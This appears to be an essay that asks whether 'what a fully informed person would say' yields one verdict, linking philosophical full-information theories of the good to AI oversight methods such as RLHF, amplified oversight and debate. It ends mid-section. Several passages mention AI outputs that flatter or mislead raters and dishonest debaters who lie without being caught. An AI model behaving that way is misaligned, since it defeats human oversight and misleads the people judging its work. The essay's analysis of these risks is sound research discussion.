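# Is There a Single Fully Informed Human Judgment?

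## What does "what a fully informed person would say" mean, and who relies on it?

People change their minds as they learn more about an option, and they usually trust the later judgment more. Two fields have based a standard on this habit. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever that person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed judging an AI system's output by what a person would say about it if they understood it as well as the system does. Both groups speak as though a fully informed person would give one judgment. But a person can learn the same facts in different ways, and might say different things depending on how they learned them.

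Suppose a company asks an AI system for a supply contract, and the system returns several thousand pages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for AI safety, uses a long contract as an example because even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it. Suppose also that this contract saves the company money in most years but exposes it to a heavy loss in a rare bad one. The AI system has calculated both figures and has information about how the supplier has treated other customers. The director who has to sign has none of this information, so her current opinion of the contract is a poor guide, and it is tempting to ask what she would say if she had it.

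For some questions, the answer does not depend on her. Shah and colleagues also mention a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The rules of Go determine which moves lead to a win against best play, and an informed observer's opinion is only evidence about that. Some questions about the contract are like this, such as whether a court would enforce a clause. But whether the saving is worth the risk depends on what the director and her company care about, so knowing contract law is not enough to answer it.

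### Why alignment researchers want such a standard

Developers usually train a chatbot on human opinion through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare the chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers the raters prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with that model. Nothing in the process checks whether the raters understood what they were rating. If the director rates contracts after twenty minutes' reading, training will favour contracts that look good after that much reading.

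*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the general risk that, once AI systems can do things people cannot evaluate, human feedback will reward behaviour that is only superficially good, including misleading information and flattery. A mild version of this problem already exists. Shah and colleagues report that models that stand in for human raters tend to favour longer answers. Raters may be rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, or they may be tired and using length as a shortcut.

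Google DeepMind's remedy is *amplified oversight*, which many other researchers call scalable oversight. It uses AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Shah and colleagues define its aim as feedback on an AI output that is as good as a human could give if that human "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". This is a reduced version of a more ambitious principle, informed oversight, under which developers could rule out misalignment if people knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs. Amplified oversight attempts this for one output at a time.

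No real rater is fully informed, so researchers look for ways to get closer to that standard. In debate, the method Shah and colleagues plan to focus on, two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. The director would read only the few lines of the contract that one of the systems had flagged and decide whether they defeat her purpose. In related work on eliciting latent knowledge, researchers look for ways to get a model to report the information it has.

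Results so far are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds bugs in code, did better than individual humans, but humans working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had knowledge that the judge lacked. Research continues, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists AI critics and debate among the proposed mechanisms. These experiments mostly measure how close a rater with AI help comes to the right answer on questions that have one, so they are less informative about what a rater should aim for when there is no answer key.

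The wording of the DeepMind definition matters for that case because it refers to "the correct decision", and informed oversight likewise requires people to endorse outputs *correctly*. Shah and colleagues list primacy and recency effects (extra weight on whatever comes first or last) among the biases that could affect ratings, and they warn that a persuasive explanation could lead a rater to defer to the AI every time. They leave open what form the human's involvement should take, but they treat these effects of presentation as errors that developers might avoid or correct with a model of human bias. Correcting an error requires a correct verdict, and the definition supplies one only if the person who understood everything and reflected without limit would settle on a single answer.

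### The older version in philosophy

Philosophers call the corresponding view a full-information account of the good, and its appeal comes from ordinary cases. In an example from *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995), a thirsty person stops wanting a drink on learning that it is poison, and the later desire looks like the better guide. Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, a Victorian work that later writers treat as the source of the idea, considered defining a man's good on the whole as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and fully realised them in imagination. The "now" matters because some conduct changes what a person wants, so that he ends up content with a worse life and never regrets it. If asked afterwards, he would approve of whatever had happened to him. Sidgwick found the definition intelligible but too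 elaborate to be what people commonly mean, and he preferred a reading on which a person's good also carries a dictate of reason. In 1979 Richard Brandt described the informing as a kind of treatment, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person confronts a desire with all the available relevant information, represented repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time, and the desire counts as rational if it survives. Velleman (1988) examines this procedure in detail.

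Much of the later debate targets a formula that Railton gave in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his own constitution, circumstances and history. Railton then asks what this idealized person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. Asking what A+ wants for himself would give odd results, because A+ has no use for more information, for instance, while A may need it badly. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make things worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Clear liquids are therefore in Lonnie's objective interest, and for Railton something is good for a person, in a non-moral sense, if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of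 that person. Railton adds, in a qualification that becomes important later, that the liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body and situation, and that Lonnie-Plus's preference merely reflects those facts.

Amplified oversight has much the same structure as Railton's account. Both take an actual person, add knowledge, and give the resulting verdict an authority that the person's present verdict lacks. But amplified oversight is not a theory of the good, and its hypothetical human needs to understand one output, whereas A+ understands a whole life. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, also has this structure. A forum post, *Against utilitarianism*, considers the philosophical objections as they bear on this proposal. Those objections are serious. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information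 Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues against the ideal of a single standpoint that takes in all of one's possible lives. Railton's version is still debated, and Zhuang (2025) concludes that in its current form it cannot explain how facts about a person's informed desires give that person reasons.

Alignment researchers and philosophers also share the practical problem of getting the knowledge into the person. Brandt partly explains how to do this, since repetition, vividness and timing are all features of how someone delivers information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, makes a related point against Railton, that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what that self could reliably convey to me.

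### Notation

Let F be the relevant facts about an option, such as everything the AI system knows about the contract. A *presentation*, p, is a particular way of conveying facts to a person. It covers which facts are conveyed and their order, wording, medium and pace. The *evaluator* is the person whose judgment serves as the standard, here the director. The *informed state*, s(p, F), is her state of mind after going through p. Her *verdict* in that state, v(s(p, F)), may be an approval or rejection, a score, or a ranking of several options.

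The phrase "what she would say if she knew F" mentions F and leaves out p. It picks out one verdict only if at least one of the following holds:

- v(s(p, F)) = v(s(q, F)) for every pair of admissible presentations p and q, so that the way she learned the facts makes no difference to what she says.
- One admissible presentation, p\*, is *canonical*: there is a reason to prefer it that is not itself an arbitrary choice. The standard is then v(s(p\*, F)).

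"Admissible" excludes presentations that nobody would describe as informing her, such as ones that contain falsehoods, hide facts she would care about, or come with threats. A great many remain, since ten facts can be presented in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order can be worded in many ways.

In the director's case, let p begin with the yearly saving, then give the size and probability of the bad-year loss, and end with a former customer of the supplier who went bankrupt under similar terms. Let q begin with the bankruptcy and end with the saving. Both are accurate and contain the same facts. If she would sign after p and refuse after q, then "what she would say if she knew the facts" has two candidate answers, and neither is due to ignorance of those facts.

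The type of verdict also matters. Suppose she gives scores out of 100 and the company signs anything above 50. If she gives 62 after p and 71 after q, the scores differ but lead to the same decision, so she has an informed decision but no informed score. If she gives 45 and 62, the decisions differ too, so she has neither.

### The argument for indeterminacy

*Indeterminacy* means that there is no single correct answer. The argument that the fully informed verdict is sometimes indeterminate has six premises, each open to challenge.

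1. *The right verdict on an option is the one the evaluator would give if she knew F.* This is the standard itself, in its strong form. A critic can weaken it and treat the informed verdict as evidence about something that holds anyway, like an expert's view of a Go move. Railton's remark about what makes clear liquids good for Lonnie points in this direction. If the underlying facts about a person are definite, then two conflicting informed verdicts mean that at least one of them is a bad reading of those facts.

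2. *A person comes to know F only through some presentation.* Railton passes over the process and simply grants A+ complete and vivid knowledge. If such a state is possible, and depends on F alone, then p drops out of the notation. Railton does see a difficulty nearby. He observes in a footnote that giving someone the necessary information may disturb the very psychology one is trying to measure, and he says that the subject needs a "perturbation theory".

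3. *More than one presentation is admissible.* One can tighten the rules until a single presentation is left. Whoever does this owes a justification for the rules, and if the justification is poor the arbitrariness has only moved.

4. *For some options, admissible presentations lead to different verdicts.* This is a claim about human psychology, so experiments bear on it. Railton hoped that it might turn out false, or at least not matter much. A large change in belief, he reasoned, is a series of small ones, and people can often say how a small change would affect a desire, as with Lonnie and the milk. One might extrapolate from there all the way to A+, provided that the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he conceded was "a big 'if'". He also observed that people whose beliefs grow more alike tend to grow more alike in their desires. Fixing everything A+ believes might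 therefore fix most of what he wants, but this too depended on an "if" that Railton called big: that the description of A+ really does settle all his beliefs.

5. *No admissible presentation is canonical.* Opponents can reply with a particular procedure for informing people, a model of the person's underlying values, or a preferred idealisation (a specified change to the person, such as more time or fewer errors). They then have to give a reason for choosing it over its rivals.

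6. *If admissible presentations lead to different verdicts and none is canonical, then there is no single verdict the evaluator would give if she knew F.* This follows closely from what the phrase requires. Someone might still keep a standard going by other means, for example by accepting any option that the evaluator would approve after at least one admissible presentation, or only those she would approve after all of them. Both rules are usable. They pass different contracts, though, so the choice between them needs a defence of its own.

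The conclusion is that the standard gives no single verdict on options where different admissible presentations lead to different verdicts. The standard still works for all other options. How much the conclusion damages it therefore depends a good deal on how many options are affected and how important they are.

### What indeterminacy is not

Indeterminacy is easy to mistake for ignorance, because either can leave a developer with ratings that are hard to predict. Collecting more ratings can resolve only ignorance. Imagine a complete table of what the director would say after each admissible presentation. If the director would say "sign" in every row, there is a single answer, and anyone unsure of it is merely ignorant. If the director would say "sign" in some rows and "refuse" in others, even someone who has memorised the whole table cannot say what the informed director thinks, because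 there is no single answer.

Indeterminacy also differs from disagreement between people. Two directors might disagree even though each has a stable informed verdict, and a vote or negotiation between them would then have definite inputs. Indeterminacy can arise with just one director, when more than one informed verdict is possible for her. If she later votes with others, somebody has to decide which of her possible verdicts to count.

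Ties are a separate case. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which he thinks would make A's good "pluralistic" but not problematic. That seems right, because "either would be fine" is itself a verdict, and A+ could reach it after every presentation. The director who would firmly sign after p and firmly refuse after q is not indifferent on either occasion.

### The argument among alignment researchers

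Alignment researchers make two complaints about human judgment, and these support different conclusions. The first is about error. Some researchers argue that RLHF, debate and iterated amplification (which builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones) all reward claims for being convincing or palatable to a human, whether or not they are true. This is harmful mainly because people make systematic mistakes and find some falsehoods more compelling than the truth. These researchers conclude that a method that works only if humans converge on rational behaviour has not solved the alignment problem.

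Advocates of debate have a partial answer, which is to design the game so that honesty wins. Shah and colleagues say this works only if lying without getting caught is harder than refuting a lie, and they describe whether it is harder as a major focus of current work. Both sides assume there is a truth for the judge to miss. The complaint about error could be correct even if the fully informed verdict is determinate.

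The other complaint, which is much closer to indeterminacy, is about the plan to make human raters more accurate by giving them time to deliberate, better incentives and AI assistance. The critics point out that people are not very consistent even in settings that look neutral, and that their conclusions shift with fairly arbitrary changes to what they have been reading or how someone frames the arguments. If so, it is unclear what a single scale of accuracy would measure. The critics add that people may regard their snap judgments and rules of thumb as an important part of being human, in which case removing them would be a substantive choice about values rather than just noise reduction. They propose instead that AI systems learn an account of human values that is robust to human inconsistency and disagreement, without first trying to make people consistent.

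Supporters of human oversight reply that someone would still have to check, with some form of human input, whether an AI system had learned such an account correctly. They also make a more modest claim, that an action is not in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging it. This claim is hard to dispute when people would reject the action under every reasonable set of conditions. It helps less when they would approve the action under one set and reject it under another, because someone then has to decide which conditions are best, which raises the question of canonical presentations again.

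In the notation, changing a reading list changes the selection and order of facts, while changing a framing changes the wording. The critics therefore claim that admissible presentations lead to different verdicts, and they doubt that any one presentation is canonical. Their case also needs evidence about how often verdicts change and on what kinds of question, which they do not supply. If a director's answer depended on presentation for only one contract in ten thousand, the company would still have a serviceable standard, but it would not if the director wavered on every close decision.

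## Can a person be put in a state of knowing all the relevant facts?

How the facts are presented would not matter if a person could simply be in a state of knowing every relevant fact, as Railton supposes his idealised adviser, A+, is. Critics of full-information accounts have mostly argued that nobody could be in such a state. Defenders have replied either that somebody could, or that a theory of the good does not require such a person.

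### Memory and attention

The most obvious obstacle is that people forget. If the supply contract runs to 3,000 pages and the director reads a page every two minutes, she needs 100 hours, and by the last clause she will have forgotten much of the first. The problem is far worse for decisions about a whole life. Loeb, whose objections are mostly of this practical kind, points out that a person might need multiple lifetimes to learn everything relevant to how to live.

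Brandt asked only for the information available at the time, which makes the task smaller. But Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of the day. Fresh fruit would have saved a sailor dying of scurvy even before anyone knew that it cured the disease, and it would be odd to say that fruit became good for sailors only when somebody published the evidence.

Defenders can instead still require knowledge of all the facts but improve the person who has to know them, as Railton does when he gives A+ unlimited powers of thought. Loeb doubts that this helps, because such a being would break the laws of human psychology. That objection seems weak, because those laws describe how human brains happen to work, and nothing in physics rules out a brain with more capacity. A director with perfect recall of 3,000 pages would be unusual, but the idea isn't contradictory,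 and people already extend their memories with notes and searchable files.

Attention is harder to deal with. Rosati describes the ordinary hope as one of having enough information *simultaneously*, and a person can remember a fact without having it in mind. The director may remember the clause about bad years and still not be thinking of it when she picks up the pen. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, with its repetition, vividness and good timing, is partly a treatment for this. One could also stipulate that she has every fact in mind at once. But then someone has to say how strongly each fact should strike her, and it is unclear what it would mean for a probability and the story of a bankrupt customer to be equally vivid.

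### Facts about what a life is like

Some facts may be impossible to convey by description. Shemmer shows that a full-information account requires such facts even for a choice between two films. The person choosing needs information about the films and the capacity to understand it, but she also needs to know what effect each film would have on her, and only someone who has seen them knows that. By the same reasoning, an adviser on whole lives must have experienced every life open to the person she advises.

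Sobel's 1994 argument works through the ways in which an adviser might get this knowledge. A pair of lives from Norlin (1995), who reviewed Rosati's paper, is enough to illustrate all of it. In one life a woman pays sympathetic attention to other people. In the other she is resolutely obtuse, and freely tells her friends their faults without noticing how they take it. Her adviser, an idealised version of herself, has to say which life would be better for her. The possibilities branch like this:

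- The adviser hears about the two lives without living them (the *report* model).
- The adviser lives both (the *experiential* model).
  - She lives them in succession and keeps her memories (the *serial* version).
    - Her memories of one life leave the next as it would have been.
    - Her memories change the next life.
  - She forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all her memories at the end (the *amnesia* version).

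Sobel rejects the report model because some experiences are revelatory, meaning that living through them gives a person information she cannot get any other way. An adviser who has always been obtuse could read a complete account of an attentive person's life and still not know what it is like to wince at a friend's embarrassment. The idea resembles Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and who seems to learn something when she first sees red. Philosophers still dispute whether Mary learns a new fact or only gains an ability, such as imagining red.

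Anton Tupa, who defends a desire-based view of well-being in his 2006 doctoral thesis, gives a different reply. He finds it hard to see why knowing what something is like should matter much to evaluating it. If he is right, an adviser might be able to assess a life flawlessly without living it, using only knowledge that can be stated in sentences. Everyday practice gives him some support. People choose cancer treatments from survival figures and other patients' accounts, and nobody expects them to have had the treatment first. But people who talk to former patients usually ask what it was like, so they seem to think it relevant. The report model is probably good enough for lives close to one's own, but it is more doubtful for Norlin's pair, where one life largely consists of a sensibility that the other lacks.

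In the serial version, the adviser lives the attentive life and then the obtuse one. An obtuse person does not notice things, but the adviser now remembers decades of noticing. Her memories would leave the obtuse life as it was only if she could recall them and be unaffected, which is hard to believe of anyone who really lived those years. If the memories do affect her, she lives a third life, that of an obtuse woman who knows what she is missing, and learns little about the one she was supposed to assess. Reversing the order does not help, because she would then begin the attentive life remembering how she had slighted her friends, and might spend much of it feeling guilty. The two orders would therefore leave her in different states, although she would have lived the "same" pair of lives in both.

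Amnesia removes that interference. The adviser lives each life as a newcomer and forms an opinion while living it. She thinks the obtuse life is lonely when she is attentive, but thinks the attentive life is exhausting when she is obtuse. When her memories return, she has to reach one verdict from these two opinions. She could weigh them against each other, but nobody has said by what rule. A fully informed adviser ought to agree with herself at different times, but that doesn't rule out the conflict, because amnesia keeps her from being fully informed while she is living the obtuse life.

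A related difficulty arises even without amnesia or an exotic adviser. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone considering marriage who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. More facts about either outcome would not obviously help her. Her preferences depend on the option she takes, so they give her no fixed standard for comparing the two.

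Sobel himself thinks the problem arises because theorists remove limits from the adviser that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). People value things partly because they have one life and do not know what all the others would have been like. He also suggests that the adviser might go mad under the strain, or come to despise the actual person so much that she wishes that person dead. These suggestions are weaker, since a defender can stipulate that the adviser is sane and benevolent. But Shemmer observes that to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at her well-being, so a theory that needs a benevolent adviser already uses the notion it was supposed to define.

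### Learning changes the learner

Sobel asks whether the adviser could get the information. Rosati is more concerned with who the adviser would be after getting it, and she makes two arguments about this.

One of them grants that a fully informed adviser is possible but questions her authority. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. To understand how the obtuse woman's friends feel when she lists their failings, the adviser has to empathise with them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care about an empathetic adviser's wishes. In Norlin's summary, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's desire for hard problems is little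 evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

Railton worded his account to deal with this kind of case, by asking what A+ would want A to want. Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even the leading critics regard this wording as an improvement. But the adviser still has to adjust her own desires to fit a different person, and Shemmer asks by what standard she should do so. An adviser with a trained palate should presumably not recommend expensive wine to someone who would hardly taste the difference. The natural explanation is that the drinker would get too little pleasure from it to justify the price, but pleasure and well-being are among the things the account was meant to explain.

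Rosati could press the point further, but, as Shemmer reports, she does not require the adviser to be the same person in the ordinary sense. The adviser can have authority as long as her standpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person want a wider view. Rosati is more troubled that becoming fully informed involves so many changes of personality that some of them might be for the worse.

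In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that the changes would be beneficial. He also argues that the account can consider a person's ideals about what kind of person to be, because they are part of what already motivates her. If the obtuse woman half wishes she were kinder, that wish counts, and an adviser with more empathy is then no stranger to her. This is a good reply if she has such a wish, but if she is content to be obtuse, it is less clear by whose standard the new empathy is a benefit. The adviser would say that it is, but her authority is what is in dispute. Norlin treats the whole matter as an empirical question about whether real people would care what their advisers wanted for them.

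Rosati's other argument is that the adviser is not a coherent being. Norlin explains it with an ice cream example. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't give a person new tastes, so she can try both and compare. But someone choosing between the attentive and the obtuse life is choosing whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them, and normal people must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change her personality to suit each, and would have none of her own from which to prefer one. In a footnote, Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who defends an old view that comparisons between people's welfare have a counterpart within a single person. If so, the two lives are no easier to compare when one person has lived both.

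Norlin objects that Rosati never proves the adviser impossible, and shows only that trying to picture one raises puzzles. This seems fair. A good novelist can write a convincing saint and a convincing brute and still know which she would rather be, so a person can sometimes appreciate opposed sensibilities without losing her own. Beaulieu also thinks that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints. Rosati can answer that the novelist only partly grasps the brute, and that *full* appreciation is different. Neither side has shown how fully a person could appreciate opposed sensibilities before losing her own preferences.

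But even if Norlin is right that the adviser keeps a personality, an adviser who started out attentive and one who started out obtuse might each come to understand both lives thoroughly and still prefer different ones. So the possibility of a fully informed adviser does not imply that there is only one.

### The same facts in different forms

Brandt describes a Harvard professor weighing an offer from Los Angeles, and recommends that he ask himself whether he would prefer the new position after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that this question has no definite answer, because one can represent the same fact in many ways, and different representations have different effects on what a person wants.

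Suppose the job in Los Angeles requires a fifty-minute drive each way, which adds up to 400 hours over a year of 240 working days. The professor could think of the drive as 400 hours, as a line of brake lights ahead of him, or as the only part of the day when nobody can ask him for anything. All three are accurate. Brandt's instruction to represent the fact vividly doesn't determine which one he should use, since he can imagine both the brake lights and the solitude vividly, and they would affect his view of the job in opposite ways.

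Brandt might say that the professor should represent each fact in every accurate way. But there are endlessly many accurate ways, and their combined effect would presumably depend on how many pictures the professor called up for each number and which came last. Or Brandt might say that one way of representing a fact is ideal, but then he needs a reason for choosing it. Without such a reason, the list of facts does not determine the professor's state of mind. In the notation, the informed state s(p, F) depends on p even when p leaves nothing out.

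Velleman's objection would apply even to a professor with perfect memory and unlimited attention, because it does not depend on any limit to what a person can know. It also applies to short documents and everyday decisions, whereas most of Sobel's and Rosati's difficulties concern comparing whole lives. The director does not need to have lived as the supplier to sign a contract, but she has to represent a probability of loss in some way to take it in.

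The medium in which facts are presented can matter as well as their wording. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, describes Jackie, who is happy with her life, especially her marriage, and does not know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in this position and judges the woman's life most pitiable. She says that if that happened to her, her life would not be worth living. That afternoon she comes home and finds her husband and sister together. Campbell suggests that she might then judge her own life less harshly than the film character's, because she now gives weight to friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Her verdict in the cinema may have been cold and hasty, or defence mechanisms may be distorting her verdict at home.

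Campbell leans towards the informed verdict Jackie gives from inside the life. The only new thing she learned at home was that the story was her own, and she had already considered that possibility and said what she would think of it. So she had the important facts about the marriage both times, first as a story about a stranger and then as facts about her own home. She could not have learned them for the first time in both ways.

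Sometimes the facts permit more than one rational choice. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that was rationally permitted, but not required, by what he knew. He now wants the actual person to convert too. Another informed self, equally rational and with the same facts, might never have converted. The two give opposite advice, though neither has made a mistake. Here the end point may depend on the route a person took to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised this worry, called path dependence, about idealised reflection in general.

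### Asking for less than full information

One objection to Sobel's tree is that he expects too much of the adviser. On this view, each branch fails only if the adviser must never err. Otherwise, an adviser who misjudges an unfamiliar life, or who contradicts herself between bouts of amnesia, is simply imperfect. And nobody could be infallible. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a bomb will go off if a certain program stops, and we ask a moral adviser whether to spend effort on defusing it. In some cases of this kind, neither a utilitarian nor a believer in strict duties would get the answer right. If one such failure were enough to disqualify an adviser, it would disqualify the advisers of every moral theory, so Sobel's argument would prove too much.

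This reply works if the adviser's verdict is only evidence about something else, as with a Go move. It helps much less if her verdict is what *makes* one life better for the person. She can err only if there is a right answer, and on this second view the right answer is whatever she says when properly informed. If she favours the attentive life when informed in one way and the obtuse life when informed in another, we need a standard independent of both to call either verdict a mistake. A defender could also keep the adviser by saying that the two lives are incomparable, but would then have to give up the single ranking.

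Campbell accepts an imperfect adviser. His account concerns only how good a life is to experience from the inside, and his adviser compares possible lives two at a time, with a points system to settle ties and circles (cases in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A). Ten lives would need 45 comparisons. He wants the ranking to be accurate even if it is not perfectly precise, and he compares the difficulty to that of ranking ice cream flavours. He hopes that advisers would eventually converge, and that one who could not appreciate some life at first would come to do so after living enough others. A points system will always produce a ranking, but a different way of awarding points could produce a different one. Campbell also notes that Railton's theory leaves room for idealised agents to disagree.

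Sobel criticised full-information accounts in 1994, but his *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends idealising. David Enoch had argued that people who think desires ground a person's good have no reason to prefer idealised desires to actual ones. Sobel replies that information gives the person a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. His example, also about ice cream, is a careful test of someone's favourite flavour. The testers clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour.

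Sobel thus treats order as a problem that a good procedure can remove, and for ice cream he is surely right, since each spoonful leaves the taster much as she was. Norlin's contrast between flavours and lives shows why the method may not carry over. Living obtusely for forty years changes the person who has to judge the next life, and only amnesia could undo that change. A contract falls somewhere in between. The reading leaves the director's tastes intact, but she cannot forget the story of the bankrupt customer before she reads about the yearly saving.

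Other defenders ask for less information. Murphy holds a simple desire-fulfilment theory, which does not appeal to hypothetical desires, but he points out that Sobel and Rosati attack a condition of *full* information, and that a theory that requires less might avoid their objections. Norlin similarly thinks Rosati might accept an account in which "fully informed" meant knowing all that the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

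Fumagalli develops the modest view at length. He distinguishes theories of welfare by the preferences they count:

- *actual* preferences, which are the ones people happen to have;
- *informed* preferences, which people are able to form on accurate information and careful judgment;
- *ideal* preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

He gives up ideal preferences as untenable and defends informed ones. In his view, information comes in degrees, people can be well enough informed without being perfectly consistent, and how much they need to know may justifiably vary with the person and the choice.

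This looser condition avoids most of the worries about impossible advisers. A patient who has read the survival figures and talked them over with two doctors is informed in Fumagalli's sense, and nobody doubts that such patients exist. But the condition also allows more ways of being informed. The director who read about the bankruptcy first and the director who read about it last both have accurate information and have thought carefully, so the condition gives no reason to prefer either of them. That may be harmless in welfare economics, where a policy adviser may only need to know roughly which options leave people better off, but it is a more serious gap for someone who wants one verdict from one person.

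Shemmer partly sides with the defenders. He thinks Sobel and Rosati succeed against the usual form of the account, but that one reading of Railton can avoid their argument. On this reading, the adviser may not want the actual person to do anything that it would be unreasonable for her to do. Advice counts only if someone could in principle justify it, either to her or to a person she has good reason to trust. So the informed convert could not simply tell his unconverted self to follow him. But Shemmer argues that this version, the only one he finds coherent and determinate, conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

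Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, finds a problem that would remain even if informing people were easy. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which is broadcasting only dull news. Unknown to him, there is a music festival near his flat, and idealised David would want him to go. Zhuang asks whether observers can tell that this is what idealised David would want, and finds trouble either way:

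- If they cannot, David's good seems to rest on something that only David could report, and the account threatens to become circular.
- If they can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and it loses the independence that Railton wanted for it.
- If they can tell because David *would* love music once informed, it is unclear why that should give a reason to the actual David, who may feel nothing for music.

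Zhuang tends to agree with Rosati and Sobel that informing the adviser is difficult, but does not rely on that claim. Fumagalli's retreat to informed preferences does not obviously help in David's case, because a brief introduction to music might change his preferences as surely as omniscience would.

### No informed state, or many

This literature conflates two conclusions. One is that nobody could be in a state of knowing all the relevant facts, and the other is that a person could be in many such states. They cannot both be true if "knowing" has the same sense in each. Some of the arguments imply that the set of informed states s(p, F) the evaluator could reach through admissible presentations is empty, and others imply that it has members.

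| Argument | What it supports if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Loeb on the lifetimes that learning would take | No state for actual people, but little against idealised ones |
| Sobel on the report model | No state, where an option includes experiences that description cannot convey |
| Rosati on the chameleon adviser | No state from which to compare very different lives |
| Sobel on serial lives | No undistorted state, and a different distorted one for each order |
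| Sobel on amnesia | Many standpoints, one for each life |
| Velleman on representation | Many states, even for a mind without limits |
| Campbell's Jackie and Shemmer's convert | Many states, with conflicting verdicts |
| Rosati on what a person cares about; Zhuang | Neither: the state may exist, but its authority is in doubt |

If the set were empty, "what she would say if she knew the facts" would describe nobody's verdict on anything. That would be the more damaging result, but it is also harder to believe. A thirsty person who learns that the drink is poison knows enough to refuse it, whatever else he has failed to experience. The arguments for an empty set are strongest for choices between whole lives and for very demanding standards of full information. A defender can avoid them by giving the adviser greater powers or by requiring her to know less.

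Neither reply answers Velleman's objection. A stronger mind still has to represent each fact in some way, and a lower standard allows more ways of presenting the facts. So under the defenders' best replies, the evaluator can be informed, but usually in several different ways. This doesn't matter if she would reach the same verdict in each of them, as she would about the poisoned drink. The cases of Velleman's professor, Jackie and the convert make it plausible that verdicts sometimes differ, but these cases are invented, and experiments are needed to find out how often real people's verdicts differ in this way.

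## Why does presentation change a human verdict when it would not change an ideal reasoner's?

Bayesian probability theory, the standard theory of ideal reasoning, describes how a perfectly rational person would revise her degrees of belief as she learns facts. It implies that the order in which she learns them makes no difference to her final beliefs, which leaves little room for cases like Velleman's professor, at least where belief is concerned. Real people fall short of this ideal in several ways, and each can let presentation affect their verdicts.

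### Order and the ideal reasoner

Suppose the director wants to know whether the supply contract will leave her company better off, and before reading anything she gives this claim, H, a probability of 0.5. When a Bayesian reasoner becomes certain of a fact, she *conditions* on it, so her new probability for H is her old probability for H given that fact. The easiest way to calculate this is to multiply her old odds on H by the fact's *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the fact if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

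Let A be the fact that a similar firm saved money with this supplier, and B the fact that another customer went bankrupt under similar terms. A has a likelihood ratio of 4:1, which favours H, and B has a likelihood ratio of 1:3, which counts against H.

- If she learns A and then B, her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 (a probability of 0.8) and then to 4:3.
- If she learns B and then A, her odds go from 1:1 to 1:3 (a probability of 0.25) and then to 4:3.

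Odds of 4:3 are a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57. Her opinion halfway through depends heavily on which fact came first, but her final opinion doesn't, because the order of multiplication does not affect the product.

The order makes no difference even if the two facts are not independent. If learning A first changes how much B shifts the ideal reasoner's belief in H, then learning B first makes a compensating change in how much A shifts it, because both orders must end at the probability of H given A and B. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) call this a trivial implication of the theory, because "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A".

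The result rests on strong assumptions. The director must remember everything she has learned, at full strength, and have drawn every implication of it. She must become certain of each fact, and the order in which she learns the facts must carry no information of its own. Her question must also be about what is true rather than what she wants.

### Fading and over-adjusting

Fading memory can make her verdict depend on which fact she reads first. Suppose that by the time she reads the second fact, her earlier conviction has lost half its strength. Halving the strength of evidence means taking the square root of the odds, so 4:1 fades to 2:1. If she read A first, B then takes her to 2:3, a probability of 0.40. If she read B first, odds of 1:3 fade to about 1:1.7, and A takes her to about 2.3:1, a probability of 0.70. If she signs whenever H is more likely than not, she refuses in the first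 case and signs in the second.

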